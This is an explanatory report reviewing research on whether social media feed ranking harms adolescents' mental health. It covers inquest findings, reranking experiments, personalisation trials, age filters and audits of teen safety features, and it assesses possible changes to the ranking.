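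An inquest can examine one person's life far more closely than a survey can. According to the coroner's findings, Molly did not seek out everything she saw, and her depression alone does not explain what happened. The findings are also consistent with a loop, in which a girl who was already ill received material that made her worse. But an inquest has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened to her with a different feed. An English inquest also does not decide who is legally liable.

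While the inquest was under way, Meta told Fortune (2022) that it had never allowed content that promotes or glorifies suicide and self-harm. It said that between April and June 2022 it had acted on 98.4% of the suicide and self-harm content it identified on Instagram before anyone reported it. This figure covers only posts that Meta had identified under its rules, so it does not contradict Meta's later finding that its tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts in the body-image study. Those were posts that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, and its tools were not designed to find most of them.

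According to ABC News, TikTok staff called some of the company's published moderation figures "largely misleading" because they did not account for "the content that we miss". Kentucky's complaint cites self-harm videos that had gained more than 75,000 views before TikTok removed them.

### When the same topics help

Some young people find comfort in posts about what troubles them. Beyond the feed, Instagram also connects them with friends, and Meta's surveys suggest that many think the app as a whole does them good. According to Raychoudhury, 51% of teenage girls who had felt lonely in the past month said Instagram made things better, and 13% said it made things worse. For sadness, the figures were 57% and 9%. Body image was the exception among the 12 problems Meta asked girls about. Of those who struggled with it, about a third said Instagram made them feel worse and 22% said it helped.

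Raychoudhury was Meta's head of research and was answering critical press coverage. The survey also asked about Instagram in general, so a girl whose friends cheered her up by message would count as helped by the app, even if her feed had made her feel worse. Still, the answers are a reason to doubt that everything a sad teenager sees online deepens her sadness.

Beat, a UK eating disorder charity, found that 77% of respondents thought online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders. One said that accounts showing life after an eating disorder had been a comfort "when nobody in my real life seemed to relate". Others had received harmful recommendations after engaging with supportive communities. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports both experiences among 31 UK adults with a current or past eating disorder.

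The ranking may be partly responsible for this mixture. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, the patients received an average of 139 videos about recovery in a month, and 39 that promoted eating disorders. Those who got more of one nearly always got more of the other. The correlation was 0.91, and 0.81 after controlling for the total number of videos each person received. If the same people watch both kinds of video, collaborative filtering will tend to treat the two kinds as similar, however different their messages are.

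A recovery hashtag does not reliably separate helpful posts from harmful ones. A study of 250 TikTok posts with such hashtags found that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as comparisons of weight or romantic portrayals of starvation. Even a sincere warning can do harm. In *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026) mention an adolescent girl whose feed had filled with videos intended to combat anorexia. She said the videos inspired her to eat less.

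## Does the ranking itself harm children?

Meta's body-image study could not distinguish between the possible explanations for its findings because the researchers did not change what the teenagers saw. To test whether the ranking causes harm, researchers would take similar children on the same platform, randomly give some of them a different ranking, and compare how the two groups felt weeks later. The children all have to stay on the platform because a girl who leaves Instagram also loses her friends' messages, which may matter more to her than the feed.

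Companies routinely run experiments like this, as Meta did with Reels. But no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned under-18s to different rankings on a major platform and then measured their mental health. Outside researchers would need parents' consent, and their usual tool, a browser extension that rearranges a web page, can't change the phone apps where most people scroll. *Curating your Feed*, a trial registered for 2026 and 2027, will teach Instagram users to shape their own feeds, but it is recruiting people aged 18 to 35.

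### When Instagram stopped showing posts in order

The nearest substitute is Instagram's switch in 2016, when it began ordering everyone's feed by predicted interest instead of by time. In *The Dark Side of Social Media*, Mandile (2025) compared people who had an Instagram account with people who had accounts only on other platforms, before and after the switch. The data came from a Dutch survey in which the same people are questioned repeatedly.

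This method is called difference-in-differences. If Instagram users' average wellbeing fell from 70 to 66 on a 100-point scale, while other people's fell from 71 to 70, researchers would attribute the extra three-point drop to the new ranking. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Mandile found that the switch worsened teenagers' mental health, and that neither falling stigma nor a greater willingness to report problems explained the result. The most likely reason was that the ranking favoured posts that made teenagers compare themselves unfavourably with others.

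This is the most direct evidence that ranking can harm teenagers, but they were not randomly assigned to use Instagram. If the app attracted teenagers who would have had a bad year anyway, their problems would be wrongly counted as an effect of the ranking. Instagram also launched Stories in August 2016, so the ranking was not the only new feature its users received. The 2016 ranking mostly reordered posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, so a feed of strangers' videos could have a larger or smaller effect.

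### Experiments that changed the posts

Facebook ran the best-known early experiment on feeds and mood. For a week in January 2012, it hid some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of almost 690,000 users without telling them. In 2014 it reported, in a study of "emotional contagion", that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts. The difference was about one word in a thousand. Word choice is also a poor measure of mood, since people may write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends seem unhappy.

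*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports two experiments with American adults who used X. For seven days in the summer of 2024, an extension rearranged the feeds of 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants occasionally rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in response to a question in the feed.

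| Emotion while scrolling | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Calm and excitement did not change detectably. In a survey after the experiment, the emotions participants reported for the week also did not differ significantly from those of the control groups.

The experiment is good evidence that a change in ranking can change how people feel as they scroll. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But participants who still had hostile posts in their feeds tended to be asked about their feelings right after seeing one. The five-point gap in anger therefore applies to the moments after reading such a post, and it may have faded soon afterward.

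*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial that looked for lasting effects. The trial tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. All 9,386 participants were adults. One ranking moved compassionate and curious posts up and insults and moral outrage down. It shifted each item by an average of about 30% of the length of the list.

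Taken together, the five rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The researchers also asked weekly, in the feed, whether the platform had made people feel angry, sad or disgusted that day. Few people answered, and their answers showed no significant difference. Participants did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

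The two trials are compatible if hostile posts cause brief anger that doesn't build up into lower well-being. Or the longer trial may have changed too little of what people saw. It could not alter feeds on their phones, and its software did not move videos and photos without captions. A similar trial on TikTok would have left much of the feed unchanged.

### When hiding nasty posts made people feel worse

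*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that removing unpleasant posts had the opposite of the expected benefit. The researchers followed 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Their extension hid "toxic" posts and comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive someone out of a discussion.

After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people who had toxic posts removed from their feeds. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Another group had a similar proportion of posts removed at random and showed no such effect, so the removal of posts in general was not the cause.

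The researchers attribute the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People can learn what their friends are arguing about even from a nasty post. It fits this explanation that the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The harm was 0.17 standard deviations for those who mainly used Facebook and 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people discuss particular topics and seldom know one another.

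Stray and colleagues did not find this harm when they moved toxic posts down the feed without hiding them, but they also used a different measure of mental health. The effect was measured in only 664 participants, so its size is uncertain, and it may not apply to TikTok. TikTok's feed of strangers' videos is more like Reddit than Facebook in this respect, and a video about dieting affects viewers differently from an insult. The finding is still a good reason to test changes to children's feeds before assuming they will help.

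### Turning personalisation off

Other researchers have replaced the ranking. The largest early test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation, and its results appeared in 2023. People who switched to a chronological feed used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes did not change detectably, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

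Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Neither feed had a significant effect on well-being.

Their political results suggest a reason for caution about that finding. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, but switching the other way did not change people's opinions. This was partly because the algorithm had led people to follow activist accounts, which they kept following afterwards.

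The same could happen with a child's feed. If a girl has followed a dozen dieting accounts that were recommended to her, a chronological feed will keep showing her their posts. A trial that turned off her ranking for a few weeks might find no benefit even if the ranking had harmed her.

Fewer studies have tested TikTok. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, studied 612 users in the European Union, where the law requires the company to offer a feed without personalisation. Turning personalisation off for two weeks reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it, regulated their use better and enjoyed it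 less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could have come from taking part in a study and recording their use every day.

These trials do not show whether any benefit would come from different videos or just from fewer videos. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, designed a trial on Douyin that could help separate the two. One group uses the app as usual, another logs out and watches as a guest without personalised videos, and a third stops using it for four weeks. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), an abstract describing a trial with the same kinds of groups, reports that people without personalisation used Douyin less even after the trial and felt they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who gave up the app reported worse mental health.

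On that evidence, changing the ranking and quitting the app can have quite different effects. The comparison is imperfect because logging out probably also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The trial plan also excludes anyone under 18.

### How large a trial would need to be

A finding of "no measurable effect" depends on what a trial could have measured. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

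5.6 / √*N*

standard deviations, where *N* is the total number of participants. For 612 people this is 0.23. For comparison, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that people who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by only 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041.

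A simple trial would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers need fewer if they measure everyone's mood beforehand. Even so, the TikTok trial could easily have missed an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook.

A small average effect can include a serious effect on a minority. If a ranking lowered the well-being of one child in ten by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations. This matters for feeds because the children at greatest risk, such as those with eating disorders, may see very different videos from everyone else. Few trials are large enough to study these children separately.

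### What personalisation does to learning

Harm can take forms other than a lower mood. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, psychologists at Vanderbilt and Ohio State universities, studied what happens when an algorithm chooses what people see while they learn about something new.

Participants learned to sort unfamiliar items into categories by examining their features. The algorithm kept a profile of each learner, listing the probability that she would look at each feature, and used it to personalise what came next. If she looked at one feature 70% of the time and hardly ever at another, her profile recorded that habit, much as an embedding records a taste for sad clips.

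According to Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025), learners with the algorithm tended to explore only a limited part of the available information and formed inaccurate ideas of the categories. The learners were also too confident in those ideas, according to the researchers quoted in The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms*.

The task had no political or emotional content, so prior beliefs and strong feelings can't explain the result. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, notes that earlier research had often looked at how personalisation reinforces existing beliefs, whereas these learners started with none. A 12-year-old learning about dating or nutrition from her feed is in a similar position and could mistake the part she has seen for the whole subject.

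But the experiment did not test children or use a real feed. A child who watches videos about nutrition can also ask her mother or a teacher. The study gives more reason to worry about learning from a narrow feed, though it did not measure how much children learn from one.

### Do adolescents respond more strongly?

Nearly all of these experiments were done on adults. Posts that briefly anger adults can probably anger teenagers too, but the size of the effect may differ. Many scientists believe that adolescents are especially sensitive to praise and rejection from their peers, and some evidence from social media supports this.

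da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, analysed the Instagram posts of 7,718 people with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 people in their thirties. In their mathematical model, users post again sooner when a post gets more likes than they expected, and wait longer when it gets fewer. The learning rate measures how strongly each surprise changes the wait.

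Adolescents' learning rate was 44% higher than adults' on average, but people of the same age varied so much that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. If both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

The researchers also modelled mood as a running average of these surprises:

*m*<sub>t+1</sub> = *m*<sub>t</sub> + η(δ<sub>t</sub> − *m*<sub>t</sub>)

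Here *m* is mood, δ is the surprise and η is how quickly mood responds. Suppose η is 0.2 and a girl in a neutral mood (0) gets 20 fewer likes than she expected on each of two posts. Leaving aside the effort of posting, which the model also counts, her mood falls to −4 and then to −7.2. If she comes to expect fewer likes, the surprises shrink and her mood recovers. In this model, mood falls when likes drop below what a girl expects, so one who has never had many likes would be fine.

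To test this, da Silva Pinho and colleagues built an imitation of a social media app in which 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 posted memes. Posts received around 30 likes each in the first phase and only 6 to 18 in the second. The younger group's mood fell by 6.0 points and the older group's by 2.7. Because the low-like phase came second, boredom could account for part of both falls, and the younger group may have got bored faster. *A comparative study of state self-esteem responses to social media feedback loops* similarly found that the kind of online feedback people received affected adolescents' self-esteem more than adults'.

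Brain imaging adds only limited evidence of harm. da Silva Pinho and colleagues scanned 96 people aged 18 to 24 and found that the volume of several brain regions, including the amygdala, helped to predict how sensitive they were to likes. This part of the study was exploratory and included no younger teenagers. The results also can't show whether years of likes had changed these people's brains or whether their brains had made them sensitive to likes in the first place. Wikman, Moisala and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Responses to Peer Feedback in Social Media Are Modulated by Valence*, found that late adolescents' brains responded differently to positive and negative comments from peers. The same would be expected of anyone who cares what other people think, and a brain response does not by itself show harm.

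All of this research concerns social feedback, meaning how other people react to what a teenager posts. Ranking determines which posts she sees, and most children on social media mainly watch. Instagram could hide every like and still rank her feed, and the girl who replays the lost-friend clip in the opening example may never have posted anything. Ranking also affects social feedback, because it determines how many people see a teenager's posts. If a ranking model stops showing her selfies to strangers, her likes will fall, and she may think people like her less.

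Self-control is more relevant to ranking. If a 13-year-old finds it harder than an adult to stop, a gripping feed will keep her for longer after she has had enough. TikTok's staff believed that minors do find it harder, but their belief is weaker evidence than a measurement. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* is a rare randomised experiment with minors. It tests whether making 269 participants aged 13 to 17 pause and decide whether to continue when they open an app disrupts habitual use. The pause comes before the feed, so the experiment does not show how different rankings would affect their self-control. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, says it is hard to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones.

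### The wider dispute about social media

Researchers also disagree about whether social media as a whole harms adolescents. *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt founded, argues that it does, based on seven lines of evidence, including young people's own views. In one survey, nearly half of Generation Z respondents wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented. The report behind the argument calls the major platforms "dangerous consumer products that harm adolescents at a massive scale", as quoted in The South First's *Designed to keep them scrolling*.

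Some of the harms on this list have little to do with ranking. Bullying and unwanted sexual advances can arrive by private message, and they would continue even if every feed were chronological.

Some economists also see a causal effect. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Makarin and Mandile (2025) conclude that causal research consistently finds harm across platforms, methods and periods, although they urge regulators to be careful because people also get a lot of value from these apps. Probably the best-known causal study in the field compared US colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the damage to students' mental health at 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so a ranking model probably didn't cause this harm. Comparing themselves with other people may have been enough to hurt the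 students.

Other researchers find weaker or more varied effects. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* describes a study in which 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 answered questions every day for 100 days about their use of different platforms, well-being, self-esteem and friendships. The effects varied between platforms and between teenagers. Daily questions can show that a teenager feels worse on days when she uses TikTok more, but not whether the mood or the use came first. Mansfield et al. (2025), reviewing earlier reviews for *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, focus on the quality of the studies, how much they differ and how far their results apply to other young people. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents'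 health at the population level, though they recognised that some individuals come to harm.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. That may seem trivial to a parent but important to a public health official considering tens of millions of teenagers. Experiments in which only a few people quit also can't measure effects that depend on whether others quit too. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may feel left out. If her whole class quit, she might benefit more, or she might lose a good way of keeping in touch.

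### Why counting hours cannot settle it

Much of this literature measures how long young people spend on social media, often poorly. Self-reported screen time does not predict recorded screen time well, as da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out. But even perfect records would not show the effect of ranking, because nearly everyone in these studies has a ranked feed, leaving too few people without one to compare them with.

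Suppose teenagers who scroll for three hours a day are less happy than those who scroll for one. The extra two hours might be cutting into their sleep, in which case three hours of any feed would do the same. The ranked videos might be upsetting them, in which case a different ranking would help even if they scrolled for just as long. Or they might be scrolling more because they were already unhappy. Any of the three would produce the same gap in happiness.

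Measuring use in hours also treats very different feeds as equal. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, two sessions each contain 20 videos, but only one session does the user any good.

Time still matters, since a ranking could harm a child by keeping her up until two in the morning. The trials that turned off personalisation suggest that ranking keeps people on TikTok longer. To find out whether the extra time or the choice of videos causes any harm, researchers could randomly divide teenagers into three groups. One would keep its usual feed, another would have a less personalised feed, and the last would keep its usual feed but stop each day after as many minutes as the second group typically watched. If the last two groups slept and felt equally well, the choice of videos would probably matter little. If the group with the less personalised feed did better, the difference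 would have come from what they watched.

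## Which changes to the ranking reduce the problem?

Platforms have already changed teenagers' feeds without waiting for a trial like that. They can exclude some videos from the candidates, score the rest differently, or reorder the highest-scoring ones before the app displays them. They can also give a child buttons that change what the system infers about her, or let her switch personalisation off.

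### Changing what the score rewards

In the earlier value-model example, a sad clip beat a football clip by 2.3 points to 1.7 because the model predicted that the girl would watch it 12 seconds longer. The platform gave 0.1 points per second of viewing. If it had given less than 0.05, the football clip would have ranked first.

Giving less weight to watch time is simple, but it also penalises long videos that the girl is glad she watched. A platform can instead ask a small sample of users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the score. Suppose a "yes" is worth 3 points, and the predicted probability of a "yes" is 0.7 for the football clip and 0.4 for the sad one. Adding these points to the existing scores gives the football clip 1.7 + 2.1 = 3.8 and the sad clip 2.3 + 1.2 = 3.5. The sad clip no longer ranks first,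 even though the girl would still watch it for longer.

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives this approach some support, since their simulated timeline ranked by people's survey answers contained less anger and sadness. But the participants were adults judging tweets, and surveys can mislead too. If few children answer, the model learns little about unusual children. One woman whom Parnell and colleagues interviewed said she sometimes almost wanted to find content that made her feel worse, and a survey might have recorded that as a preference.

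A platform can also use quality signals, which are judgements of a video that don't depend on the viewer's behaviour. A doctor's rating could lift a clear explanation of depression above a video that romanticises it, even if the girl would watch both to the end. But somebody has to decide what counts as quality, and parents might mark down a video about sexuality that a teenager badly needs. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), parents have rated more than 15 million pieces of content for the company. Meta has used such ratings to refine its rules on what teenagers may see, which is different from using them to rank the posts those rules allow.

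The obvious drawback for a company is lost engagement, but Facebook lost little or none when it stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking, or demoted borderline nudity for users who were seeing a lot of it. Both changes demoted material that may have been putting people off. Demoting videos that people can't stop watching would probably reduce engagement more, at least at first.

A short test can exaggerate how much a change to the ranking reduces total viewing. Suppose a change reduces each user's viewing by 5% but raises the share of users who stay from one month to the next from 95% to 96%. A two-week experiment would record only the drop in viewing. After five months, however, 81.5% of the original users remain instead of 77.4%, which is just enough to make up for the lower viewing per user.

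Pinterest's tests of rewards for longer-term engagement suggest that a more varied feed may retain enough users to make up for any engagement it loses at first. But better retention does not prove that users benefit, since a child may keep returning to a feed she wishes she could stop using.

### Limiting repetition

A survey about single videos can miss the effect of seeing many of them. A girl might truthfully say that each of 20 videos about loneliness was worth watching, and still regret watching nothing else all evening. Repetition limits address this after the system has scored the videos, when it can compare the candidates with one another.

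One method, diversity re-ranking, takes points off a video for each similar one already placed above it. Suppose three sad clips score 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1, and two football clips score 1.7 and 1.6. Ranking by score alone puts the sad clips first. With a penalty of 0.6 for each earlier clip on the same topic, the second sad clip falls to 1.6, behind the better football clip, and the two topics alternate. But the girl still sees all five clips. To show her fewer sad clips, the platform has to bring in other videos from further down the list or cap the number of sad clips per session.

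YouTube introduced limits of this kind for teenagers in autumn 2023. They now cover six categories, according to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*:

- videos that compare physical features and idealise some types over others
- videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights
- fights without contact, and intimidation
- videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others
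- delinquency and other negative behaviour
- unrealistic or bad financial advice

Engadget's *YouTube's new teen protections limit recommendations on potentially harmful videos* points out that teenagers can still search for these videos and that YouTube can still recommend them at least once. That makes sense for videos that are harmful only in quantity. One workout video may get a 14-year-old interested in exercise, while 30 in a row may persuade him that only one kind of body is acceptable. A ban would keep him from seeing even one, and a rule that checks each video separately would allow all 30.

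Meta has begun testing a similar limit on Instagram. It covers subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting and coping with anxiety, which Meta says can be helpful but should be balanced with other content.

YouTube's six categories don't include sadness or loneliness, so the girl in the opening example could watch videos about lost friendships all evening without reaching a limit. TikTok's plan to break up clusters of similar videos did mention sadness and breakups.

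There is little evidence on how well any of these limits work. YouTube's description doesn't include figures for how many repeats it allows or how much less of this material teenagers now see. On TikTok, Baumann and colleagues' gaming bots were steadily shown other videos, which is consistent with dispersal. But if TikTok was also dispersing sad videos about mental health at the time of the AutoLike audit, dispersal did not prevent them from building up.

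Any limit on a topic also depends on a classifier, the software that recognises which videos are about that topic. Suppose sad videos would otherwise fill 60 of every 100 places in a feed, and the platform allows only 10. A classifier that recognises 80% of them flags 48 and misses 12. The platform shows 10 flagged videos and fills the other 90 places with unflagged ones, of which 12 in every 52 are sad. This adds about 21 sad videos, so they still fill about 31 of every 100 places, roughly half the original share but three times the limit.

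Real classifiers can do far worse. The screening tools in Meta's body-image study missed nearly all the sensitive posts, so a repetition limit that relied on them would hardly ever have taken effect.

The limit can also make helpful videos appear less often, because a classifier may fail to distinguish advice on coping with anxiety from a video that makes it worse. This could affect people recovering from eating disorders, some of whom find comfort in videos about recovery.

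### Filtering by age

Instagram protects teenagers mainly by restricting which posts can reach them. Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024 and enrols teenagers in them automatically. Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content* describes three levels of restriction. The company removes posts that break its rules, hides some mature posts from teenagers, and applies a stricter standard to what it recommends to them.

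In October 2025 Meta tightened these rules to resemble film ratings for ages 13 and up, so people often call them its PG-13 standard. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), Instagram now hides or stops recommending posts with strong language, certain risky stunts and marijuana paraphernalia. Anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission to leave this setting. Parents can also choose a stricter one, Limited Content, which filters out more posts and removes comments. Meta uses age-prediction software to find teenagers who claim to be adults. In June 2026 it began extending the standard to teenagers worldwide and to Facebook and Messenger.

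The comparison with films has limits. The Motion Picture Association, which runs the US film rating system, does not rate anything on Instagram, and Meta has reworded its announcement to make this clear. A film rating also applies to a single film, while a feed could contain 300 posts about dieting that would each be acceptable in a film for 13-year-olds.

Meta's own evidence is favourable. When parents reviewed Facebook posts that the company had recommended to teenagers, fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by most of the parents. A post that 40% of parents objected to would not count towards that figure, and 2% would be six posts in every 300. Meta reported the same result for Instagram in September 2025, a month before it began rolling out the new standard, so the figure can't show what the standard changed.

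Meta also commissioned an evaluation from Alice, an online safety company formerly called ActiveFence. *Evaluation of Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), which describes the work as part of "a collaborative effort with Meta", found that Teen Accounts in the default setting received 68% less mature content than accounts in the teen version of a leading competitor, and those in Limited Content received 96% less. These figures imply that Limited Content lets through about an eighth as much mature content as the default setting, which is a more useful comparison for a parent. The percentages are relative, so they don't show how often a teenager comes across mature content.

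Most of the mature content Alice found on Instagram during the evaluation involved risky stunts or viral challenges. Meta had already restricted videos of people riding on the outside of subway trains, but its rules did not yet cover "car surfing", a newer trend that it has since added. Filters can lag behind trends because someone has to define a category before software can look for it.

### Independent tests of Teen Accounts

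Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director turned whistleblower, tested Instagram's protections in March 2025. He repeated the work that June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group. They opened test accounts with the default settings and tried 47 of the safety features that Meta had announced. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives their ratings:

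| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and Teen Account enrolment | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Red meant that a feature no longer existed or that a user could get round it in less than three minutes. Yellow meant that a feature gave some protection but had serious limitations.

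All eight features for sensitive content failed, and these are the most relevant to ranking. Most of the 30 failures, which news reports concentrated on, concerned matters such as messaging and time limits. Instagram recommended posts about self-harm and body image to the test accounts, along with videos of people being hit by cars and breaking bones. Some search protections failed when the tester misspelled a word. After a tester opened harmful posts through search, the app began recommending similar ones in Reels and elsewhere. The supervision tools did not show parents any of this.

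The review could show that a safety feature fails, but Fairplay states that it did not measure how often teenagers see harmful content. Fairplay and the other campaign groups behind the publication recommend stricter laws, but Cybersecurity for Democracy took no part in those recommendations.

BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reported that Meta disputed the findings and said the review misrepresented how its tools work. The tests also predate the PG-13 standard, so some results may be out of date. Meta's claim that its protections reduce exposure could be true even if every filter misses some sensitive posts.

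Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* describes a two-week test in spring 2025 in which five people aged 18 to 22 set up Teen Accounts to see what Instagram would recommend. The app made the accounts private and restricted messages, as promised, but all five testers said it kept recommending content that appeared to break Meta's rules, according to the Star Tribune. Five accounts are too few to estimate how common this is.

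A larger test ran from December 2025 to June 2026, after the new standard had reached the United States, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. Laura Edelson's team checked whether 86 safety features on four platforms worked as advertised and whether a child could realistically use them. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that only 35 passed. The failures included 20 of 29 features on Instagram, 12 of 24 on TikTok and 10 of 22 on YouTube. TikTok suggested searches drawn from pro-anorexia communities to a teenager's account. The company replied that its own review had confirmed its features were working as intended.

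Edelson concluded that making the safest experience the default, such as by making accounts private, "is something that works very well". Defaults also last. Meta reports that 97% of 13-to-15-year-olds have stayed in Teen Accounts' built-in restrictions. They need a parent's permission to loosen any of these, so the figure doesn't show that they are satisfied with them.

### Buttons, topic controls and resets

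User controls add a deliberate signal to the behaviour the system already records. The best evidence that they can work comes from the cloned TikTok accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Pressing "Not interested" cut cooking videos to under 5% of the feed, less than a third of their share when an account only skipped them. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each cooking video, so TikTok gave the button more weight than the view.

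In 10 of 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. The other five showed no clear difference between the two. The button is hard to find because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

Béjar's team had a worse result on Instagram. After they marked a series of videos of graphic injuries as "not interested", they received more of the same kind, including people breaking bones. They had no matching account that never pressed the button, so they could not tell whether pressing it had reduced the number of such videos. Both results may be right, since the apps and topics differ. A girl who asks for no more videos of injuries probably expects to see none, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* also notes that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what users expect.

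Buttons help only after the unwanted video has appeared. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) notes this weakness in earlier research on YouTube's controls. The buttons also work only if somebody presses them. According to Time, 56% of teenage users in a later report on Instagram said they did not report harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now".

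A reset goes further by clearing what the system has inferred, including the interests a child wants to keep. Béjar's team thought harmful content was highly likely to return after a reset, but they did not follow a reset account to find out.

### What Irish teenagers asked for

Teenagers' own views help explain why controls matter to them and why they often give up on using these controls. For *A Seat at The Table* (2026), Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues held two-hour discussions with 87 pupils aged 15 to 18 at five Irish schools. The pupils responded to six scenarios, such as opening an app to watch one video and losing an hour, and wrote their thoughts on sticky notes.

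Most of the children liked personalisation. They valued it for entertainment, learning and keeping up with friends, and one boy called TikTok's algorithm "perfect as it is". But the better a feed matched their interests, the harder they found it to leave. One girl said of personalised videos that "sometimes it's too good and I end up scrolling for ages".

They described trying to train their feeds, with mixed results. A boy who had seen an upsetting video on Instagram scrolled quickly past similar ones until they stopped appearing. Another said TikTok's feedback tools had not worked, so he had to reset the app. Some read the comments on a video to see whether others disagreed with it, and found that this brought them more videos of the same kind.

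The pupils wanted "not interested" and reporting buttons that were quick to use and had a visible effect. They also suggested:

- a way to edit the algorithm's list of their interests
- filters to block or blur nudity, violence and discriminatory posts
- age checks that don't require them to send a company their passport
- a "non-negotiable" timer that closes the app

The last idea is an unusual request for less control. The pupils knew they could dismiss the existing reminders, and one called TikTok's "performative". Another boy thought better filters would make the platform more addictive. He may be right, because a child has fewer reasons to stop watching when her feed leaves out the videos she dislikes.

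Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues write in *Teens, Algorithms, and a Seat at the Table*, a summary of the study, that the teenagers were not asking for a social media ban. However, one of the scenarios encouraged them to propose features by asking them to design one. The schools did not require pupils with significant mental health needs to take part, so the study may underrepresent the teenagers for whom these controls matter most.

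### Feeds without personalisation

Some of the Irish pupils wanted to opt out of recommendations entirely. In a non-personalised feed, the platform does not order posts by predictions from the user's own behaviour. It might show posts from followed accounts in chronological order, or show everyone in a country the same popular videos. If the girl in the opening example replayed a sad clip in such a feed, the replay would not affect what came next.

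These changes have drawbacks. A chronological feed has little to offer a newcomer, and a feed of popular videos will rarely cover a niche interest such as beekeeping. Users in the smaller TikTok trial did not enjoy the less personalised feed as much, though they regulated their use better.

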